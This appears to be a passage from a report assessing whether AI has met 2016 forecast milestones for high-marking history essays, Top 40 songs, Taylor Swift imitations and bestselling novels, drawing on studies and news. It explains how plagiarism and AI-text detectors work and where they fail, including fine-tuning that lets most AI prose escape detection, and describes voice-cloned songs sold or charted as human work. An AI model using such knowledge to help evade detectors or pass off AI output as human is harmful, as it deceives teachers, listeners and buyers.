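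The milestone for answering unsettled questions is a closer call because AI does not have to outperform anyone to meet it. The best evidence against AI having met it is the limited range of claims in chatbots' answers. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) describes an analysis of 27 AI systems, which found that their answers draw on more varied claims now than three years ago, but that even the most varied system was nearly 19% behind a simple web search. A reader with an unsettled question needs to know the serious alternatives, although search results also include claims that a good answer would leave out.

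The milestone counts as unmet on the demanding reading, mainly because nobody has tested the best models of 2026 on a broad set of unsettled questions with experts as judges. Such a test could well show that the milestone has been met.

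## Can AI write a high-school history essay that earns high marks?

Teachers already grade essays, so the Essay milestone should be easier to resolve than the one for unsettled questions. AI now earns the high grades the milestone requires. Whether its essays also pass plagiarism detectors depends on whether that term covers only 2016 software or also the kind schools use now.

An essay can meet the milestone without original research. A strong answer to the survey's question about whaling would explain that whale oil lit factories and lubricated their machines, and weigh its importance against that of coal, iron and cotton.

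### The first marks, from 2021 to 2023

Professors who marked GPT-3's college assignments in 2021 gave it mostly Bs and Cs, with a pass in history, according to a press release from the education website EDsmart that WBOC published.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported the model's scores on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take to earn college credit. GPT-4 got 5, the top score, in US history and 4 in world history. These scores are only indirect evidence about essays, because essays made up 40% of the mark in US history and multiple-choice questions and short answers made up the rest.

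Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) raised further objections in *AI, write an essay for me*. OpenAI had an interest in the result, had not published the essays or said how well the markers agreed, and had given the model a good human essay as an example.

Their own study used 90 essays that students had posted on an internet forum to get feedback on their English. They asked ChatGPT to write about 200 words on each of the same topics, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. 111 secondary school teachers rated the essays from 0 to 6 on seven criteria, without being told who or what had written them. The students' essays averaged 3.69, compared with 4.36 for GPT-3.5's and 4.68 for GPT-4's. GPT-4 was ahead on every criterion, and its lead was largest for command of the language.

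The students were not native English speakers, which partly explains that lead. The topics were also general, such as whether schools should teach children to cooperate or compete. A writer can argue either side without knowing any history, so the study could not show whether GPT-4 would get historical facts right.

### Marks since 2024

The test closest to the milestone used Poland's school-leaving exam in history. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) had eight models write three essays on each topic from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 papers, for a total of 216. The exam requires essays of at least 600 words. The team scored them by the official guidelines, and an experienced examiner checked the scores. GPT-4o averaged about 13.5 out of 15. The other seven models averaged more than 14.4 in every year and often got full marks.

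On the exam as a whole, every model did at least as well as 94% of the students. The exam papers and model answers are online, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The study does not report whether the examiner knew that AI wrote the essays.

In other studies, the markers did not know that AI had written the essays. For *AI-generated Essays* (2024), experienced raters from the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school, marked 200 essays by each of several models. The models' average scores were between 4 and 5 out of 6, which the GRE describes as competent to generally thoughtful and well developed. The 2024 models generally did better than those from 2023.

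Between March and July 2024, researchers at the Open University in Britain gave 43 markers a total of 944 scripts, some written by students and some by AI. NCFE's *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University* reports that AI passed 58 of 59 questions. Its marks were highest at level 3, the standard of English A-levels, and fell at each university level above that. Passing doesn't require a high grade, but the pattern suggests that AI does best at schoolwork.

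University markers were less generous in *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays* (2024). Across 300 marks, AI essays averaged 65.7, close to the human average of 66.9.

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), a Korean study, analysed the scores that three university students of Korean gave to 24 AI essays and six by schoolchildren. The AI essays averaged 71.79 out of 100 and the children's 53.44. Nearly half of the gap came from correct spelling and a suitably formal tone, while the children did better on creativity of content. At high-school level, the gap was only 8.63 points, but that figure rests on just two student essays. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o.

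University grades also provide indirect evidence that AI writing earns top marks outside experiments. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026) reports that at a large university in Texas, the number of A grades in certain courses has risen by nearly a third since ChatGPT appeared. The rise was greatest where students did their written work at home.

### Invented sources, weak use of evidence and stock phrases

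Early chatbots often cited books and quotations that did not exist. This had improved greatly by August 2026, when a historian of the First World War gave Claude Fable 5 an old university assignment. In Generative History's *no more muddling through*, the historian describes how the model searched for sources online, read several of the historian's own books and wrote a research paper on shell shock among Canadian troops. The historian checked the long quotations and a sample of the page numbers, found no mistakes and judged it "an A to A+ paper". The historian says that a year earlier the best models still invented quotations and could not cite page numbers.

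This was one paper, and the marker knew AI had written it. But it was 12 to 15 pages long and aimed at advanced university students, so a school essay should be well within the model's ability.

Weak use of evidence has been harder to fix. The Historical Association's *Using Large Learning Models in the History Classroom* describes a course in which students criticised essays by Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, and other chatbots. The students found that the essays outlined a topic but missed subtler points in the recommended reading.

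Trzoss and colleagues found a related weakness in newer models' answers to the exam's short questions. When asked which of three documents was the oldest, most models recognised the documents but put them in the wrong order. On a similar question about two passages from a chronicle, six of the eight models failed on every attempt. They tended to reason from a text's content and ignore who had written it and when, which history students are taught early to consider.

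Models also agreed too readily with the question. Some essay topics make a doubtful claim, such as that wars with Turkey were the main cause of Poland's decline in the 17th century, and expect students to challenge it. GPT-5.4 argued in favour of such claims two-thirds of the time. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68, almost the same as the 14.69 for those that took the right side. The marking scheme therefore rewards a fluent, well-organised case even when the conclusion is poor. This is a good reason to doubt that the models reason like historians, but the milestone only requires high grades.

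AI essays have also remained formulaic. In Herbold and colleagues' study, every ChatGPT essay began its last section with "In conclusion", and most opened with a broad statement about the topic. GPT-4 also used words such as "might" much less than the students did. Historians need these words because their evidence is often incomplete. Three years later, Fable 5's paper got a top grade, although the historian who praised it found the writing dull and the findings "pretty boilerplate".

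### Why a new essay passes a text-matching check

Plagiarism detectors in 2016 compared an essay with a huge collection of web pages, publications and earlier students' work. A typical program split the essay into short, overlapping runs of words, turned each run into a number and looked for the same number in an index of the collection. It then showed the teacher how much of the essay matched and the sources it matched.

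A language model seldom sets off a plagiarism detector because so many sentences are possible. If three words would fit equally well at each point, a run of eight words could come out in 3⁸, or 6,561, ways, and a sentence of 24 words in about 282 billion. Hardly any of those sentences exist in the detector's collection of texts. Common phrases and quotations will still match, but they also match in essays that students write themselves.

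The best test under real conditions took place at the University of Reading in England in the summer of 2023. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers set up accounts for 33 fictitious psychology students and used them to submit 63 take-home exam scripts written by GPT-4. The researchers did not improve the answers, and the markers did not know about the experiment.

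The markers raised no concerns about 94% of the AI scripts. They raised concerns about the other four, but mentioned AI in only two of those cases. The AI scripts scored about half a grade higher than the real students' work, or roughly five points out of 100, though some of the real students had probably used AI as well. The exception was a final-year course, in which the three AI essays did worse than most students' essays.

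Of the 63 scripts, 17 were essays of around 1,500 words, submitted through a system with a text-matching check. Nobody flagged any of the 17. The other 46 were sets of short answers, submitted through a system without such a check. The Open University likewise concluded from its marking study that older plagiarism detection methods do not work for AI.

### Software that looks for AI writing

Respondents in 2016 were almost certainly not thinking about detectors of AI writing, since no language model could yet write an essay convincing enough to need one. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a detector for GPT-2 in 2019, and that by 2024 two-thirds of American teachers in one survey used AI detectors regularly. Many universities advise their staff against using them.

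In January 2026, the head of England's exams regulator told a parliamentary committee that cheating with AI was a growing concern in coursework for subjects such as history, as Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reported.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) built several AI-text detectors in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, and their method illustrates how such programs work. They took 4,000 summaries of scientific papers from before ChatGPT, had 23 language models rewrite them, and trained a neural network to tell the originals from the rewrites. The network scores each text, and the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of human texts. Unlike a text-matching program, such a detector cannot show the teacher a source, so a student who denies using AI has little to dispute except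 a score.

A detector learns the patterns of particular models, so it can fail on text from a new one. A version trained only on GPT-4's rewrites caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any model from GPT-5 onwards.

Commercial detectors receive regular updates. The table compares three tests from 2026. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero, two leading products, on samples of human and AI writing. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on their summaries. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of Pangram and general-purpose models, using a collection of about 36,000 documents that included student essays.

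| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | 3% |

The high miss rates in the second row are for human work that AI rewrote. The 3% in the last two rows is for texts that AI wrote from scratch, which is the relevant case for the milestone. One of Desai's co-authors works for Pangram, but the result was almost the same for Google's Gemini, which is not a specialised detector. The researchers asked Gemini who had written each text, which any teacher with access to a good chatbot could do.

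Detectors are less reliable when people and AI share the work. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged between 38% and 80% of human summaries that AI had lightly edited. The evidence is mixed on AI text that someone has reworked to hide its origin. The same paper reports that detectors missed almost all of it, while a study cited in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that Pangram made almost no errors.

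### Can teachers tell?

Experience with chatbots seems to help people recognize AI essays more than experience with essays does. In *ArguGPT* (2023), 43 English instructors identified the source of an essay correctly 61.6% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. They reached 67.7% after seeing the answers to a first round. Training at the Open University improved markers' detection of AI scripts overall but not at A-level standard, and it led them to accuse more real students.

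People who often use chatbots for writing are far better at recognizing AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave five such people 300 non-fiction articles. Their majority verdict was wrong about only one article, a better result than most of the software compared. They relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary but also noticed subtler signs. A teacher who has read hundreds of chatbot essays may acquire the same skill, although few schools could have five people read every essay.

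### Has AI met the Essay milestone?

AI met the milestone in April 2023 on the generous reading, which takes "plagiarism detectors" to mean the text-matching programs of 2016. By then teachers had rated GPT-4's essays well above students' work, and the model had earned a top score on the US history exam. Neither result came from history essays alone, but the Polish marks have since removed most of the doubt. Nobody tested the essays with text-matching software at the time, but the way such software works made it fairly predictable that they would pass, and the Reading experiment later confirmed this.

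That was three years earlier than the aggregate forecast of 2026, although the forecast date for a 50% chance ranged from 2023 to 2036 across the survey's two ways of asking the question. Earlier graders disagreed about whether ChatGPT's essays were good enough.

On the stricter reading, AI has not yet met the milestone. Several models consistently get nearly full marks, but an essay now also has to get past the AI-text detectors that many schools use, and the best of these catch about 97% of texts written entirely by AI.

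A leading lab might be able to train a model to avoid detection. Some models' rewrites already get past Pangram most of the time, though their developers apparently weren't trying to do this. But no lab has shown a system that routinely writes top-grade history essays the best detectors miss. Labs also have little reason to build one, because its most obvious users would be students who want to cheat.

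## Can AI make a hit song, or pass for a famous artist?

By early December 2026, songs with AI-generated singing had reached No. 1 on South Korea's largest streaming service and No. 58 on the main American singles chart. None is known to have reached the US Top 40, but the Top forty milestone only requires a song good enough to get there. The Taylor milestone requires a song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a new one by a particular artist, regardless of its chart position.

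### From prompt to finished recording

A language model that writes lyrics produces perhaps 300 words, and someone still has to compose a tune, sing it and record the instruments. A music generator produces the sound itself. A CD-quality recording contains 44,100 measurements of the sound wave per second, so a three-minute song has almost 8 million, or twice that in stereo, which is too many for a model to predict one at a time.

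Developers therefore start with a compression program called a neural codec. One half turns sound into a much shorter sequence of codes, and the other half rebuilds the sound from them. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, describes a system that uses only 200 codes per second, or 36,000 for three minutes. A transformer learns to predict these codes much as a language model predicts words, guided by a written description of the music. When someone types "sad country ballad", the model produces codes until the piece is long enough, and the codec turns them into audio. Other systems use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until music that fits the description remains.

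Meta's system made only instrumental music. To sing, a model also needs lyrics and must learn from examples how singers pronounce and time the words. OpenAI's Jukebox did this in 2020 after training on 1.2 million songs. It could sing in the style of a chosen artist, but it took about nine hours to make a minute of music, and the results were noisy and lacked repeated choruses. By spring 2024, the commercial services Suno and Udio could produce clear, well-structured songs within minutes. Neither company has published its full design. If a user supplies only a theme, a language model writes the lyrics for the music model.

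The result is a single recording with the voice and instruments already mixed. A producer who wants to change only the drums has to isolate them first with another program, called a stem separator.

The system has to both write the tune and sing it. A person may supply the lyrics on the generous reading, but not on the demanding one.

### Which chart is the "US Top 40"?

The phrase most naturally means the top 40 places on the Billboard Hot 100. Each week Billboard, a music trade magazine, ranks songs by their combined streams, radio audience and sales in the United States. Streams by paying subscribers count for more than free streams.

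"Top 40" is also the name of a radio format, and Billboard's Pop Airplay chart ranks 40 songs by how often stations with that format play them. A song can top this kind of chart with fairly few plays. Cantor (2026), in *Ariana Grande's "Hate That I Made You Love Me" Officially Earns #1*, reported that the song reached the top of a chart for a related format, hot adult contemporary, with about 5,013 plays in a week. The radio chart would probably be harder for an AI song to enter than the Hot 100, because station staff choose what to play, while a craze on social media can push a song up the Hot 100 without them.

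The Hot 100 has become slightly easier for new songs. Michigan Public (2025) reported that since October 2025, Billboard has normally removed a song that falls below No. 25 after 26 weeks, which frees places in the lower part of the top 40. But a star can still fill many places at once, as Taylor Swift did that same month when the 12 songs on her new album took the top 12 places.

### The songs that have charted

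The table lists the best-known cases in order of date.

| Song | Chart and peak | AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heart on My Sleeve", Ghostwriter (April 2023) | None | Voices of Drake and The Weeknd | Writing, production and the original singing |
| "Verknallt in einen Talahon", Butterbro (August 2024) | No. 48, German singles | Singing and music | Lyrics |
| "How Was I Supposed to Know?", Xania Monet (2025) | No. 1, Billboard R&B Digital Song Sales; No. 30, Adult R&B Airplay | Singing and music | Lyrics |
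| "Walk My Walk", Breaking Rust (2025) | No. 1, Billboard Country Digital Song Sales | Apparently the whole recording | Unclear |
| "Like a Prayer", Josh Fawaz (2026) | No. 2, ARIA's top 20 Australian singles | Singing and drums | The song itself, a 1989 Madonna hit, and production |
| "Rubberz", Fenix Flexin (2026) | No. 58, Hot 100 | Disputed, probably most of it | Disputed |
| "The Adult I Dreamed Of", MEOMURU (2026) | No. 1, Melon Top 100 (South Korea) | Singing | Songwriting, lyrics and editing |

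The two American chart-toppers of 2025 are weaker evidence than they appear. Few people now buy downloads, and a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on the country chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). At the usual price of $1.29, that is about $1,300 worth of downloads. Monet's place on a radio chart is more impressive, because stations had to choose the song. But Telisha Jones, a poet in Mississippi, wrote Monet's lyrics and used Suno to turn them into songs.

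"Rubberz" is the most important case for the milestone. Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin released it on 5 June 2026, and listeners immediately suspected AI, as XXL's *Fenix Flexin's Viral Song 'Rubberz' Has People Convinced It's AI* reported. Flexin denied it, saying in a reply quoted in Complex's *Fenix Flexin Shuts Down Claims That AI Was Used for Rubberz* that the unfamiliar voice was a "fake uk accent" with effects added.

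The evidence against that account came in late July and early August. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated* (2026) describes how the producer Medasin easily reproduced the vocal style with the music generator Treblo. Medasin also pointed out that one audio snippet of "Rubberz" had Treblo's former name, Sonauto, in its filename. When Flexin posted the separate vocal and instrumental tracks as proof that he had made the song, Medasin showed that a stem separator could have produced them from a finished recording. Treblo then released a detector for its own output, which rated the song "very likely Treblo". The company says the detector wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000. Treblo gains publicity from a hit, so its detector's result is weaker evidence than the filename, but both point to Treblo as the source.

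*So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* (Catlin, 2026) reports that Flexin then admitted AI had played a part, though not in the recording process. Medasin's theory is that Flexin layered real singing over Treblo's output to make it look authentic. If so, the system didn't produce everything in the released version, although the added singing probably wasn't what made it popular. Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts* also judged that AI had played the main part, and called the song one of the biggest records of the year.

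The Korean and Australian hits were more successful, but people did more of the work. The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026) reports that two experienced producers are behind MEOMURU and that their lyrics, about how adulthood differs from what children imagine, helped make the song popular with people in their 30s and 40s. The song came out in June, spread as background music for short videos and reached No. 1 on 13 November.

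Fawaz's version of "Like a Prayer" was still fourth on its chart after 16 weeks in the top 20 (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia bans AI-generated music*). It was also a radio hit, and Fawaz credited the AI vocals and drums only after a backlash (Jenke, 2026, *Josh Fawaz Adds AI Credit To Madonna Rework Following Backlash*). Both songs are good evidence that an artificial voice need not put listeners off, but poor evidence that a machine can compose a hit.

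### What charts and streaming services forbid

In January 2026 the Swedish branch of IFPI, the record industry's international body, barred a song by an AI artist called Jacub from the national chart because it was mainly AI-generated. In July IFPI (2026) announced principles for official charts worldwide, which require a recording made with generative AI to be "substantially human made" and the AI service to be lawful and properly authorised. IFPI applied the principles at once to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and is working with national groups on more than 20 others.

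Australia followed within a month. ARIA (2026), the country's record industry association, excluded wholly AI-generated tracks from the chart dated 31 August onwards, and can also remove ineligible songs from past charts. It defines "AI-generated" broadly, to include any recording in which AI performed the lead vocal or a key instrumental part, so a song like Fawaz's would no longer qualify.

Under such rules, a song that fully met the Top forty milestone could not chart, however many people liked it. But IFPI's list includes no American or British chart, and "Rubberz" entered the Hot 100. Billboard uses a detector built by Deezer, a French streaming service, to identify AI tracks on its charts, according to Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026).

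In the same article, the former composer Steve Canfield points out a gap in the rules. Software can detect the traces AI leaves in a recording, but no test can show whether a person or a machine wrote a melody or a verse. Jacub's team defended its song by saying that human songwriters had made it, and chart officials had no way to check. Anyone judging whether the milestone has been met has the same problem, because people who use a music generator may exaggerate or hide their own share of the work.

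Streaming services did not follow ARIA in removing AI tracks (Barnett, 2026, *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist*). Spotify forbids imitating an artist's voice without permission, but otherwise accepts AI music. Apple Music has tags for AI-generated recordings and compositions. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations.

### Many uploads, few listeners

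Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that they make up more than half of all uploads on peak days. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) describes a study that also counted tracks made with some help from AI. About a third of the AI tracks the study found had been submitted as human-made.

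But AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Fraudsters upload tracks and have bots play them to collect royalties. If 85% were still fraudulent, real people playing AI tracks would account for 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. The number of uploads is therefore almost no evidence of whether AI can write hits.

The low share of streams is not a fair measure of quality either, because Deezer's policy on recommendations makes AI tracks harder to find and some people avoid them on principle. In a July survey by the research company Luminate, cited by Canfield, 38% of Americans said they were less interested in music made with generative AI and 28% said they were more interested. Most songs by people also fail, but 90,000 AI tracks a day is about 33 million a year, and so few have charted anywhere that AI clearly does not produce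 hits routinely.

### Is No. 58 good enough?

On the generous reading, AI met the Top forty milestone in August 2026, when evidence emerged that Treblo had made most of "Rubberz". The song reached number 58 on the Hot 100, and a more famous singer or a bigger marketing budget could easily have lifted it into the top 40. Treblo is a small company, and one of the best resourced labs could probably do better with a year and a large collection of recordings. The song came out before the ten-year mark, and the aggregate forecast was 2027, so respondents were about right.

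This verdict is debatable. Flexin already had fans, and the argument over whether the song was AI probably attracted extra listeners. Stereogum's critic called it "genuinely terrible". However, many other hits also owe their place to fame or controversy, and critics dislike plenty of them. A bigger worry is that nobody outside the studio knows how much Flexin and the producer, Purps on the Beat, changed.

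The milestone has not been met on a strict reading. No song that a machine wrote and performed without help has reached the top 40 of the Hot 100, let alone routinely.

### Can listeners tell AI songs from human ones?

The largest listening test is a survey by the polling company Ipsos for Deezer, which published it in November 2025. About 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks, two of them made by AI, and 97% failed to identify which were which.

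That figure is easy to misread, because a person apparently had to be right about all three tracks to pass. Someone who tossed a coin for each would fail 87.5% of the time. Still, only 3% passed, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing. This suggests that listeners tended to make the same mistake, perhaps taking AI songs for human ones, rather than simply being unsure. With so few tracks, though, the result depends heavily on which ones Deezer chose.

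*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) reported a more careful experiment. Listeners heard pairs of songs, one made by people and one that a user had made with Suno, and had to pick out the AI song. They did little better than chance when the two songs were unrelated. When the songs were similar in style, they were right about two-thirds of the time, often because of the voice or the sound quality. It is harder to tell whether an odd sound comes from the AI or the genre when comparing, say, a jazz ballad with a metal song.

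This matters for the Taylor milestone, where the comparison is always with very similar music. The listener is also "experienced" and knows how the artist sings, writes and arranges songs, so a song that sounds perfectly human may still be obviously not by Swift.

Euronews' *'Rubberz'* (2026) took the song "Rubberz" as proof that fans and artists can tell when music is AI-generated. But these listeners knew Flexin as a rapper and were hearing a synth-pop song in a strange accent, so they had reason to be suspicious before they noticed any flaw in the sound. The case also attracted attention because people saw through it, and nobody can count the AI songs that listeners never questioned. After MEOMURU's success, the critic Park Hee-a told The Korea Times that the public can no longer distinguish AI music from human music. That was an opinion too, and the album description had disclosed the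 AI vocals.

### Copying a voice

The usual way to imitate a famous singer is voice conversion. A person sings the song, and a program extracts the words, timing and pitch from the performance. A second program, trained on recordings of the famous singer, then produces the same words and notes with that singer's tone. This is similar to voice cloning for speech, but it is easier in one way because a human performer supplies the phrasing and emotion.

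An anonymous musician called Ghostwriter made "Heart on My Sleeve" like this in April 2023. It got millions of plays on social media before Universal Music, which represents Drake and The Weeknd, had it taken down about two weeks later. The voices were convincing, but listeners knew from the start that they were fake, so this was not a blind test.

In May 2023, it came to light that someone had sold fake unreleased songs by the singer Frank Ocean to collectors of leaked music for a total of about 13,000 Canadian dollars. The seller told *Vice* that a musician had made the songs with AI-generated vocals. The buyers were devoted fans who had never heard the songs before, which is almost exactly the situation in the milestone. They may have been less careful than listeners in a formal test because they wanted the songs to be real, but spending their own money also gave them a reason to be careful.

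The same confusion happened on a larger scale in autumn 2025, when many listeners to "I Run", a dance track by the British act Haven, thought they were hearing the singer Jorja Smith. One of the producers said the vocal was his own singing, transformed by Suno. Streaming services removed the song after complaints of impersonation, and a version with a human singer later entered the UK Top 40.

In all three cases, people supplied the composition and either sang or produced the track. To meet the Taylor milestone, a machine would also have to write the way the artist does. In 2020, Jukebox let users choose an artist as well as a genre to imitate, but its recordings were too muffled to pass for new releases. When Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio in June 2024, they alleged that the services could produce vocals very close to those of Bruce Springsteen, Michael Jackson and ABBA. The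 record companies had an interest in stressing the resemblance, and many of their examples imitated existing songs, which is easier than writing a convincing new one.

### Why nobody has run the Taylor Swift test

A proper test would mix machine-made songs with real ones that the listeners had never heard. Swift's fans already know her released songs, so the organisers would need unreleased recordings, which only Swift and a few associates could provide. Training a system on her catalogue without her permission would also risk a lawsuit.

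The law has made unauthorised tests riskier since 2023. In 2024, Tennessee banned using AI to copy a person's voice without consent. Suno and Udio block prompts that name artists. ArtistDirect reports that Warner has settled with both services and Universal with Udio, and the industry now wants AI companies to license its music. Licences could make tests possible, but so far they have mostly led to other uses. Complex describes a deal between Spotify and Universal that would let fans remix songs by artists who agree to take part, but a remix of a known song would not count as a new song.

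Few labs would choose to provoke the world's best-known pop star, so the lack of a public success is weak evidence that a leading lab couldn't do the task.

On the generous reading, AI met the Taylor milestone in November 2025. By then cloned voices had fooled experienced fans, and ordinary listeners in the Deezer survey could rarely pick out music that AI had composed and performed. A lab that could train on one artist's whole catalogue, and pick the best of thousands of attempts, could very probably combine the two abilities. The aggregate forecast was 2027, about a year later. This is one of the least secure of the generous verdicts, because nobody has publicly tested the two abilities together.

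On the demanding reading, the milestone is unmet. Nobody has demonstrated the whole task with no human singing or composing and with listeners who know the artist's work well. Listeners could tell AI songs from similar human ones two-thirds of the time, which suggests that typical AI music would still have failed in 2025.

The respondents who gave probabilities thought Taylor was about twice as likely as Top forty to be feasible within ten years. Yet a song that experienced fans took for a new Taylor Swift single would almost certainly be good enough for the Top 40, since even the lowest-charting track on her 2025 album reached No. 12.

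## Can AI write a bestselling novel or story?

The Novel milestone requires an AI system to write a novel or short story "good enough" for the *New York Times* best-seller list. Like the Top 40 standard, this one depends on both quality and factors that have little to do with the work itself. Respondents in 2016 expected Novel to take longer than any of the other 12 milestones. The aggregate forecast was 2049, and those who gave probabilities put the chance of success within ten years at 1%.

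### How a book gets onto the *New York Times* list

Each week the *Times* collects sales figures from a confidential selection of independent shops, chains and online sellers, and weights them to represent the whole country. It doesn't count e-books that only one seller offers, and it marks titles that bulk orders may have helped. It doesn't consider literary quality. People in publishing commonly estimate that 5,000 to 10,000 sales in one week will get a new hardcover onto the list. Counting sales by the week favours authors whose fans order in advance and publishers who can attract a lot of attention at launch.

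Sales of the 2013 crime novel *The Cuckoo's Calling* show how much an author's name matters. It was published under the unknown name Robert Galbraith and had sold about 1,500 printed copies when a newspaper revealed that J. K. Rowling had written it. Within days it was the best-selling book on Amazon. The text had not changed, so it had already been good enough for a best-seller list.

Rankings also depend on which shops a list covers. WTOP's *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW* (2026) shows *Daggermouth*, a science fiction romance by H. M. Wolfe, at No. 1 for hardcover fiction in August 2026. That list comes from the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly* and uses sales from chains, independent shops and wholesalers. At about the same time, the book was only tenth at independent shops, according to Authorlink's *The Indie Bestsellers List* (2026). It had left the *Publishers Weekly* top five by the week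 ending 22 August, according to the Independent Tribune (2026).

The milestone also accepts a short story, which is odd because a story could hardly reach the bestseller list alone. Most stories appear in magazines or collections, and a collection usually sells because its author is already famous. The only sensible test is whether the story is as good as those in collections that do sell. This makes the milestone much easier, since a story may be only a few thousand words long.

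### Blind tests of short fiction

Experts who compared AI fiction with professional work in 2023 and 2024 strongly favoured the professionals. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), ten experts applied 14 tests of creativity to 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by language models. The magazine's stories passed about 85% of the tests, while the best model's passed 30%. In *Pron vs Prompt* (2024), the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron and GPT-4 each made up 30 film titles and wrote a short piece for each of the 60. Critics and scholars clearly preferred Pron's work. GPT-4 did better with Pron's titles than with its own.

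Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found a way to reverse this result. They had graduates of leading American creative writing programmes and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Readers compared unlabelled pairs of passages, one human and one AI, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

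The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on one author's complete works at a time and repeated the test for 30 of the authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage, so 50% is a tie.

| Readers | Judging | Models given instructions and examples | Model fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Style | 29% | 74% |
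| General public | Quality | 57% | 70% |
| General public | Style | 51% | 80% |

The percentages for fine-tuned models are the paper's own estimates. Those for the other models follow from its odds ratios, which look more dramatic. In a choice between two passages, if readers pick the AI passage with probability p:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

In the quality comparison before fine-tuning, the trained writers chose the human passage 73% of the time. This corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.13, which could be misread as an eight-to-one preference for the human passages.

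Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés and other patterns that make AI prose recognizable. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from ordinary models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones.

Best-seller lists depend more on the public's taste than on that of trained writers, and the public slightly preferred AI prose even before fine-tuning. But general readers hardly agreed with each other about quality. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, so the preference is an average over very different tastes. Chakrabarty and colleagues also told the writers and the models in detail what each passage should contain, so the test is little evidence of whether a model can invent a good story.

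### Why a novel is harder than a passage

A novel of 100,000 words is as long as 222 of these passages. The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the length because any passage can contradict any other, for example by changing a character's age or bringing back someone who has died. A story of 4,500 words has ten passages and 45 pairs that might conflict, while the novel has 24,531 pairs. Some models have been able to read a whole novel at once since 2023, but noticing that chapter 31 contradicts chapter 4 is harder than reading both.

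Plot is difficult for a related reason. In a detective story, a detail in chapter 3 may have to explain the murder in chapter 30, so the writer needs to know the ending early. A model that chooses one likely word after another has no plan for the ending unless someone asks for one. People who write novels with AI therefore often have the model outline the book first, then write each chapter from the outline and a summary of the story so far, and finally check the draft for contradictions.

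Repetition is hardest to see in a short test. Suppose a model ends one passage in four with a character letting out a long breath. This will seem normal in a single passage, but a reader of the whole novel will see it about 55 times. Language models favour likely choices, so the same names and gestures also appear in different books.

In the 2025 paper, Chakrabarty and colleagues said that models could not yet maintain coherence, quality and plot over thousands of words without help, but that a person could assemble a novel from shorter pieces. They put the typical cost of fine-tuning a model on an author and generating 100,000 words at $81, about 0.3% of what their human writers would charge. That figure excludes the work of turning the raw text into a publishable book. They were assessing models from 2024, and later ones may need less help.

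### Readers already buy novels containing AI text

The best evidence about whole books comes from sales. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, took a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran an AI-text detector on the full text of each novel and matched the results to daily sales. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text, so buyers, like readers in a blind test, chose without that information.

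The detector flagged more than 25% of the text as AI-generated in a fifth of the books. Those books accounted for 12.1% of sales around their launch, while the 62.9% of books with no detected AI text accounted for 71.7%. Books in the first group therefore sold about half as many copies on average as those in the second.

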